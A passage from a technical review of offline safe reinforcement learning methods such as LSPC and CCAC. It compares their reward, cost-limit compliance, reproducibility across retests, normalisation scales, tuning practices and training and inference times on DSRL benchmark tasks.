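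SafeMIL assumes that bad trips have similar costs. If the known bad trips each had a cost of 20, while half the unlabelled trips had a cost of 0 and half had a cost of 60, the unlabelled trips would have the higher average cost, 30, and the training signal would be reversed. The learned cost also has no fixed unit, so a user can't set a limit of, say, 10 violations. *OSIL* (2026) uses the same kind of data to estimate how likely behaviour is to be undesirable, again without recorded rewards or costs.

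Haroon and Fleming provide the most direct comparison with per-step costs. They train a value network on judgements about which of two clips is safer, score each trajectory by its average value, and imitate the trajectories with the highest scores. They choose the cut-off using yes-or-no labels on 200 random trajectories.

In a dataset of 2,000 trips, for example, the strictest cut-off keeps the best 300, of which about 30 would be labelled. The selection passes if no more than four of those 30 exceeded the limit. If over a quarter of the 300 were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trips among the 30 would be below 10%. If the selection fails, the method reports that it can't certify the data and uses a cautious selection instead.

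This method met the limit on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, the same number as BC-Safe with a label on every trajectory. CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE, which all used costs per step, met it on five, four and two. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone met it on 11, so adding the clip comparisons raised the count by only one. The weaker labels did reduce reward somewhat. On PointGoal1 the method earned 7.2, compared with 10.4 for BC-Safe, and CDT earned more than the method on every task where CDT met the limit. Only four tasks passed the statistical test. All the labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human judges.

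When CDT trained on the certified selections, all 36 of its runs on the four certified tasks met the safety limit. These included runs on two navigation tasks where CDT had exceeded the limit by nearly 50% when trained on the full data. On these tasks, choosing better trajectories helped CDT more than having a cost label on every step of the full dataset.

Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting individual transitions, as advantage-weighted regression does, using exact cost values. Costs reached 235 and 169 on two speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 20. LSPC also weights individual transitions, but this failure doesn't directly apply to it because its critics evaluate actions, while the values in this test depended only on states.

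### Tuning without test episodes

If researchers run several versions of a policy in a simulator and keep the one with acceptable cost, those test episodes act as safety supervision beyond the dataset's labels. A user who has only recorded trips doesn't have that information.

Koirala and colleagues relaxed LSPC's latent bound $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 0.6 on most BulletSafetyGym tasks. They say they did this to improve performance against other methods, given LSPC's advantage in managing cost. This implies that they already knew how much cost LSPC incurred on these tasks. Someone training on motorway records could copy 0.25, but the training losses would not show whether 0.6 was also safe.

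Gelo and colleagues trained three policies at each of five cost budgets and reported the one with the lowest violation rate, which they measured with true safety labels in 1,000 simulated episodes. Those labels contain much more information than the one stop signal per unsafe trip that the method trains on.

Testing can take many episodes when costs vary widely. With half the data, CCAC's normalised cost on DroneCircle averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 2.09. Putting that average two standard errors below the limit would take about 170 independent episodes, and Guo and colleagues ran 60. Comparing five values of $\varepsilon$ with the same precision would take about 850. On a real road, some of those episodes would involve driving with unsafe policies, which offline learning is supposed to prevent.

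Picking the best of several noisy results also makes a policy look safer than it is. If five settings all have a true normalised cost of 1.1, and each is measured with a standard error of 0.25, there is an 88% chance that at least one appears to meet the limit of 1. Testing the chosen setting on fresh episodes would correct the estimate, but it would require more test trips.

An offline estimate would avoid the test trips, but LSPC's own cost critic is poorly suited to this because it predicts the cost of each action followed by cautious driving. Training a new critic for each candidate policy would fix this, but that critic would have to evaluate actions missing from the data.

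Some settings can be chosen without running test episodes. Zheng and colleagues set FISOR's violation value to 25 by checking the critic's average output. Haroon and Fleming choose their cut-off from labels on existing trajectories. They also kept all their settings fixed when they moved to five BulletSafetyGym tasks, and the policies met the limit on every one. But checking the data doesn't measure the policy's cost. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, below the 25% target, yet the policy trained on them had a cost of 59, against a limit of 20.

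## Measured reward, safety and computing time

Most of the evidence on LSPC and CCAC comes from simulated DSRL tasks. In each of the two original papers, the new method earned more reward than almost all the methods it was compared with while staying within the cost limit. Retests by other groups confirm this only in part, and their results conflict.

### LSPC's published results

Koirala and colleagues tested LSPC on 28 tasks with three random seeds. They averaged normalised cost over three cost limits, which were 10, 20 and 40 for MetaDrive and BulletSafetyGym, and 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

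| Method | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | SafetyGymnasium (11) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 4 of 28 |
| CDT | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 10 of 28 |
| CPQ | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 3.48 | 0.33 / 1.12 | 11 of 28 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 0 of 28 |
| LSPC-S | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 1 of 28 |
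| LSPC-O | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0 of 28 |

LSPC-O did best on the driving tasks, where it earned twice as much reward as FISOR. Most of that reward doesn't depend on the reward encoder, because LSPC-S, which draws its latent vectors at random and trains without reward, scored 0.67. The encoder made a larger difference on BulletSafetyGym, where it raised the reward from 0.32 to 0.54.

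LSPC-O's average reward on SafetyGymnasium combines 0.77 on the five speed-limit tasks with only 0.10 on the six navigation tasks, where a simulated car presses buttons, reaches goals or pushes objects. FISOR averaged 0.16 on the navigation tasks. On both button tasks, LSPC-O kept its cost low but achieved almost nothing, and its reward was slightly negative. CDT had a higher SafetyGymnasium reward than LSPC-O, but it exceeded the cost limit on five of the 11 tasks.

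The averages also don't show individual failures, such as the costs mentioned earlier of 12.5 times the limit for CPQ and 3.25 times for BC-Safe. LSPC-S, the more cautious version, is not always safer than LSPC-O. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, LSPC-S's cost was 1.28 times the limit, while LSPC-O's was 0.02 times the limit.

Averaging over three limits also makes the test easier to pass. If a policy's average episode cost is $C$, its score on MetaDrive or BulletSafetyGym is

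$$\frac13\Big(\frac{C}{10}+\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}\Big)=\frac{7C}{120}.$$

A policy with an average cost of 17 would score 0.99 and count as safe, even though it exceeds the strictest limit of 10 by 70%. Because LSPC's training doesn't use the limit, its actual costs can be calculated from its scores with the same formula. LSPC-O's score of 0.60 on DroneCircle corresponds to a cost of about 10.3, slightly above the strictest limit of 10. Its score of 0.62 on the harder pushing task corresponds to a cost of about 21.3, slightly above the strictest limit of 20.

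The comparison also mixes results from different test runs. Koirala and colleagues took the figures for BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ from the paper that introduced DSRL and used published results for FISOR.

A separate test used two LSPC-O policies, one trained on the easiest roads with the least traffic and the other on the hardest roads with the most traffic. Both then ran in other MetaDrive settings without retraining, for 20 episodes each, and stayed within all the cost limits. The policy trained in the hard setting earned more reward on easier roads than where it had trained. The policy trained in the easy setting earned less reward elsewhere, and its reward fell more on the medium roads than on the hardest ones.

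### CCAC's published results

Guo and colleagues used nine tasks and stricter limits. The limit was 5 for the six running and circling tasks in BulletSafetyGym and 10 for three speed-limit tasks in SafetyGymnasium. Each result is an average over three seeds with 20 episodes each, and the table below includes standard deviations.

| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
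| BC-Safe | 0.66 ± 0.35 | 1.14 ± 2.39 | 5 of 9 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.89 ± 0.35 | 16.72 ± 18.89 | 8 of 9 |
| CPQ | 0.66 ± 0.68 | 14.40 ± 30.48 | 6 of 9 |
| COptiDICE | 0.78 ± 0.35 | 7.43 ± 9.29 | 7 of 9 |
| TREBI | 0.60 ± 0.30 | 3.42 ± 6.55 | 7 of 9 |
| CDT | 0.90 ± 0.21 | 1.84 ± 2.51 | 6 of 9 |
| FISOR | 0.51 ± 0.30 | 0.27 ± 1.24 | 1 of 9 |
| CCAC | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.39 ± 0.94 | 0 of 9 |

CCAC earned about as much reward as CDT with roughly a fifth of the safety cost. On seven of the nine tasks, it earned the highest reward among the methods that met the cost limit. The exceptions were CarRun, where CDT and CPQ earned slightly more, and the speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, where CDT and BC-Safe earned more. CCAC trained without information about the test limit, whereas BC-Safe, CPQ and the Lagrangian methods trained for that limit.

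A single task can dominate these averages. CPQ's normalised cost on the HalfCheetah speed-limit task was 97.8, so the robot broke the speed limit on about 978 of 1,000 steps. Without that task, CPQ's average would fall from 14.4 to about 4.

FISOR's average cost depends even more on one task, CarRun, where its normalised cost was 2.37. Its costs on the other eight tasks add up to 0.06. The same paper's reduced-data tests include a result for CarRun with all the data, and there FISOR's cost was 0.00. Using that figure would lower its average from 0.27 to below 0.01, and CCAC would no longer be the only method within the limit on every task. FISOR's reward on CarRun also differs between the two tests (0.73 and 0.78), so the figures probably come from different runs. FISOR would still have earned far less reward than CCAC.

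### Why the two tables cannot be merged

LSPC-O's cost of 0.20 on BulletSafetyGym can't be compared directly with CCAC's 0.39 because the two numbers are on different scales. A policy with an average cost of 8 on a circling task would score 0.47 in the LSPC table, which is within the safety limit, but 1.6 in the CCAC table, which is over it.

The rewards also use different scales. DSRL and the LSPC paper scale a policy's reward between the lowest and highest rewards in all the recorded trajectories, while Guo and colleagues use only the trajectories that meet the cost limit. If all the trajectories earn between 50 and 450, but those within the limit earn between 100 and 300, a policy that earns 250 scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second.

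On the second scale, a policy can score far above 1 by breaking the limit, as BEAR-Lag did on BallRun with a reward of 2.07. FISOR scored 0.76 on the same task in the CCAC paper and 0.18 in the LSPC paper. The results come from different runs, but a gap that large is probably due to the different scales. Converting between the scales would require the highest and lowest rewards among the trajectories within the limit.

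Other papers add further combinations of limits.

| Test | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koirala and colleagues | 20, 40 and 80 | 10, 20 and 40 | 10, 20 and 40 |
| Guo and colleagues | 10 | 5 | Not tested |
| Keswani and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Haroon and Fleming, main tests | 20 for speed, 25 for navigation | Not tested | Not tested |

The task sets also differ. CCAC's nine tasks include no driving or navigation, so its average leaves out the tasks where LSPC did best and worst.

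### A retest of LSPC at stricter limits

Keswani and colleagues tested LSPC's official code when they evaluated FOCAL. They used 26 tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 episodes per run.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium (9 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 16 of 26 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 14 of 26 |
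| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 11 of 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0 of 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0 of 26 |

LSPC exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, six of the nine driving tasks and CarRun. It stayed within the limit on all five speed-limit tasks, where it averaged a reward of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for FOCAL. It also earned more reward than FOCAL on the three driving tasks where it stayed within the limit. On the driving tasks overall, FOCAL earned almost the same reward as FISOR but had a higher cost.

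Stricter limits alone would raise LSPC's normalised costs. Each new limit is half the strictest limit in the corresponding original set, so the same episode cost gives a normalised cost 24/7, or about 3.43, times as high. The ratio is the same for both sets because each has three limits, each double the previous one.

FISOR's results can be used to check this conversion, because FISOR trains the same policy whatever the limit. Its rewards on all 17 BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive tasks are identical in the two papers, so the figures evidently describe the same policies. Its original cost on DroneRun was 0.16, which converts to 0.55, the same cost as in the FOCAL paper. On the four navigation tasks that both papers include, however, FISOR's costs in the LSPC paper are about half what the conversion implies. Its SafetyGymnasium average of 0.11 in that paper is therefore probably too low, but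 correcting it would not put FISOR near the limit.

For LSPC, the conversion predicts some results well and others badly.

| Task | Original cost, converted | Cost in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, easiest road, least traffic (EasySparse) | 1.58 | 1.57 ± 1.43 |
| Driving, medium road, medium traffic (MediumMean) | 0.38 | 1.21 ± 0.51 |
| Driving, hardest road, medium traffic (HardMean) | 1.95 | 0.84 ± 1.19 |
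| CarButton1 | 0.38 | 3.36 ± 1.42 |
| CarRun | 0.45 | 2.06 ± 1.04 |
| DroneCircle | 2.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The stricter limit explains the whole change on EasySparse, but on CarButton1 the measured cost was about nine times the prediction. The conversion predicts that LSPC would exceed the limit on 11 of the 26 tasks. It did exceed the limit on 11, but only six of those were among the predicted tasks. LSPC's original results therefore already implied many failures at these limits, but they were a poor predictor of which tasks would fail.

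### How far the measurements of LSPC disagree

Wang and Zhang also retested LSPC, at a cost limit of 10. LSPC trains without a limit, so converting all three sets of results to average cost per episode makes them comparable. Each cell below gives the normalised reward, then the unnormalised cost per episode. The SafetyGymnasium column covers the nine tasks that appear in both papers.

| Test of LSPC | MetaDrive | BulletSafetyGym | SafetyGymnasium |
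|---|---|---|---|
| Koirala and colleagues | 0.72 / 5.0 | 0.54 / 3.5 | 0.47 / 7.7 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 0.59 / 6.1 | 0.43 / 1.6 | 0.49 / 12.9 |
| Wang and Zhang | 0.71 / 10.9 | 0.50 / 8.8 | Not tested |

The rewards are fairly close, but the costs differ by a factor of about two on MetaDrive and more than five on BulletSafetyGym. Both retests found higher costs on MetaDrive than the original paper did. On BulletSafetyGym, one found less than half the original cost and the other found two and a half times as much. LSPC's rewards therefore seem easier to reproduce than its level of safety.

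One possible reason is how the researchers chose which policy to test. Brahmanage and Kumar write that LSPC's original training procedure used a simulator, which standard DSRL baselines don't have. Their main results compare LSPC's final policy with other methods, and a separate comparison uses the best policies found over a million training steps. If the original LSPC results also came from the best policies, they would look safer than the results of a user who has no simulator and must use the final policy.

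The retest of LSPC may also have used a different latent bound $\varepsilon$. The published bounds are 0.25 for most tasks and 0.6 for most of BulletSafetyGym, but according to Keswani and colleagues, LSPC's code clips latent samples at 0.5. If the retest also used 0.5, the bound would have been looser on MetaDrive and SafetyGymnasium, where average cost rose, and tighter on most of BulletSafetyGym, where it fell. The rewards fit this explanation less well, because a looser bound should raise reward on MetaDrive, but reward there fell from 0.72 to 0.59. AntRun is another exception, because its cost fell to zero even though 0.5 would have been looser than its original bound of 0.25.

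### LSPC and CCAC on the same tasks

Keswani and colleagues retested LSPC on all nine of CCAC's tasks at the same limits, so the two methods' costs are comparable, although their rewards are not. LSPC's normalised cost averaged 0.41 in the retest, compared with 0.39 for CCAC in its own paper. LSPC exceeded the limit only on CarRun, and CCAC stayed within it on every task. LSPC's original results convert to an average cost of 0.66, with three tasks over the limit.

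This comparison favours CCAC because CCAC's developers reported the figures. When Chemingui and colleagues reran CCAC, it exceeded a limit of 5 on four of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. In the retest of LSPC, it exceeded the same limit on one of the eight. LSPC therefore looks safer than CCAC on BulletSafetyGym in these outside tests, although different researchers tested the two methods.

Only Brahmanage and Kumar ran both LSPC and CCAC in one study. They used the same cost limits for each method and scored the final policies. They trained every method for 100,000 steps on SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym and 200,000 on MetaDrive. This may put LSPC at a disadvantage, because the LSPC paper gives its training time for a million steps, while CCAC normally trains its critics and actor for 100,000 to 300,000.

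In one study's ship simulator, some of LSPC's ships reached their destination but none of CCAC's did. On the driving tasks, CCAC was safe but barely useful. In the same study, its MetaDrive reward was slightly negative and its safety cost was very low. LSPC-O's reward was at least 0.59 in its own paper and in both retests, but LSPC exceeded stricter safety limits on many of the driving tasks.

### What an average under the limit hides

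The standard deviations in the CCAC paper make it possible to calculate how bad the worst episode must have been. Let $m$ be the mean normalised cost, $s$ its standard deviation and $M$ the highest cost in any episode. Costs are never negative, so the mean of the squared costs, $s^2+m^2$, can't exceed $M$ times the mean cost. Therefore

$$M\ge m+\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

On CarCircle, CCAC's normalised cost was 0.73 ± 1.95, so at least one episode must have reached about 5.9 times the limit, or about 30 units of cost when 5 were permitted. The figures would roughly fit, for example, if seven of the 60 episodes reached about six times the limit and the other 53 had no cost. On AntCircle, the cost was 0.55 ± 1.57, so at least one episode must have reached about five times the limit.

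DroneCircle seems much safer, at 0.07 ± 0.54. The costs of all 60 episodes add up to about 4.2 times the limit, but the formula shows that practically all of this must come from a single episode. That flight had a cost of about 21, and the other 59 had almost none. A user might accept one bad flight in 60, but couldn't tell from the average of 0.07 that there was one.

CCAC was more consistent on the speed-limit tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, its cost was 0.79 ± 0.20. That average was closer to the limit, but the figures don't imply that any episode exceeded it.

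The FOCAL paper reports standard deviations over three training runs, and some are large enough to show that one run was unsafe even though the average was safe. On the speed-limit task for a swimming robot, LSPC's cost was 0.62 ± 1.07, where 1 is the limit. Three non-negative numbers with that mean can have such a large standard deviation only if two are close to zero and the third is about 1.86, so one policy exceeded the limit by about 86%. The Hopper result of 0.45 ± 0.78 implies one policy at about 1.35 times the limit.

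FOCAL had the same problem on CarGoal2, one of the harder navigation tasks. Its cost of 0.65 ± 1.10 implies one run at about 1.9 times the limit and two with hardly any cost. FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks, but some training runs exceeded it, so a single policy trained for deployment may exceed it too.

Keswani and colleagues note that the DSRL test measures average episode cost, although FOCAL trains with estimates of how dangerous each state is. Reporting each trained policy's share of episodes over the cost limit would show both kinds of failure.

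### Training time

Koirala and colleagues timed four methods on a desktop computer with an RTX 3070 graphics card.

| Method | Training steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,000,000 | 35 minutes |
| LSPC-S and LSPC-O together | 1,000,000 | 3.5 hours |
| CPQ | 1,000,000 | About the same as LSPC |
| CDT | 100,000 | 3.5 hours |

LSPC takes six times as long to train as behaviour cloning, which trains only one network. CDT's transformer takes about ten times as long per step as LSPC, but CDT trains for a tenth as many steps, so their total training times are about the same. FOCAL takes about three hours for a million steps, but it runs on an A100, a much more powerful card, so we can't conclude from this time that it needs less computation than LSPC.

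CCAC has to train its generator and classifier before its critics and actor. Each step of the second stage takes more computation than a step of ordinary actor-critic training, because CCAC generates a batch of state-action pairs, classifies them and updates eight critics. Its step count therefore isn't directly comparable with LSPC's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that CCAC converges more slowly than some methods on CarRun and DroneCircle, but argue that this matters less offline, where longer training doesn't cause more violations.

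Total training time also depends on the number of cost limits. CPQ must train a new policy for each limit, so three limits would take about 10.5 hours on the same desktop computer. CCAC trains only once, while LSPC trains once and then retrains its reward encoder for each new $\varepsilon$.

BCRL has adjustable limits but doesn't require long training. Brahmanage and Kumar report that it trains in a few minutes, while several other methods take two to three hours on the same hardware.

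### Time to choose an action

Training takes time only once, but a robot has to choose an action at every step. Keswani and colleagues measured how long each method took to complete 1,000 steps of the Walker2d speed-limit task, including simulation time.

| Method | Time for 1,000 steps | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Under 1 second | 0.06 | 4.10 |
| COptiDICE | Under 1 second | 0.14 | 4.04 |
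| FOCAL | 1.43 seconds | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| FISOR | About 18 seconds | 0.57 | 0.97 |

FISOR took about 13 times as long as FOCAL because it denoises each of its 16 candidate actions in several steps, while FOCAL decodes each candidate in a single pass.

Whether this difference matters depends on how often the robot needs a new action. A car that chooses an action every 100 milliseconds leaves enough time for FISOR, which needed about 18 milliseconds in this test. A robot that adjusts its joints 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds per action, which would be enough for FOCAL but not for FISOR on the same hardware. DRCORL avoids the delay by using its diffusion model only in training, and Guo, Zheng and colleagues report fast action selection as one of its main advantages.

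This timing test did not include LSPC or CCAC, but both should be fast. LSPC-O chooses an action by running one encoder and one decoder, without generating 16 candidates or evaluating critics. CCAC runs a single actor network with two hidden layers of 256 units and updates its remaining budget with one subtraction. It doesn't use its cost critics, generator or classifier to choose actions, so they don't slow the trained policy.
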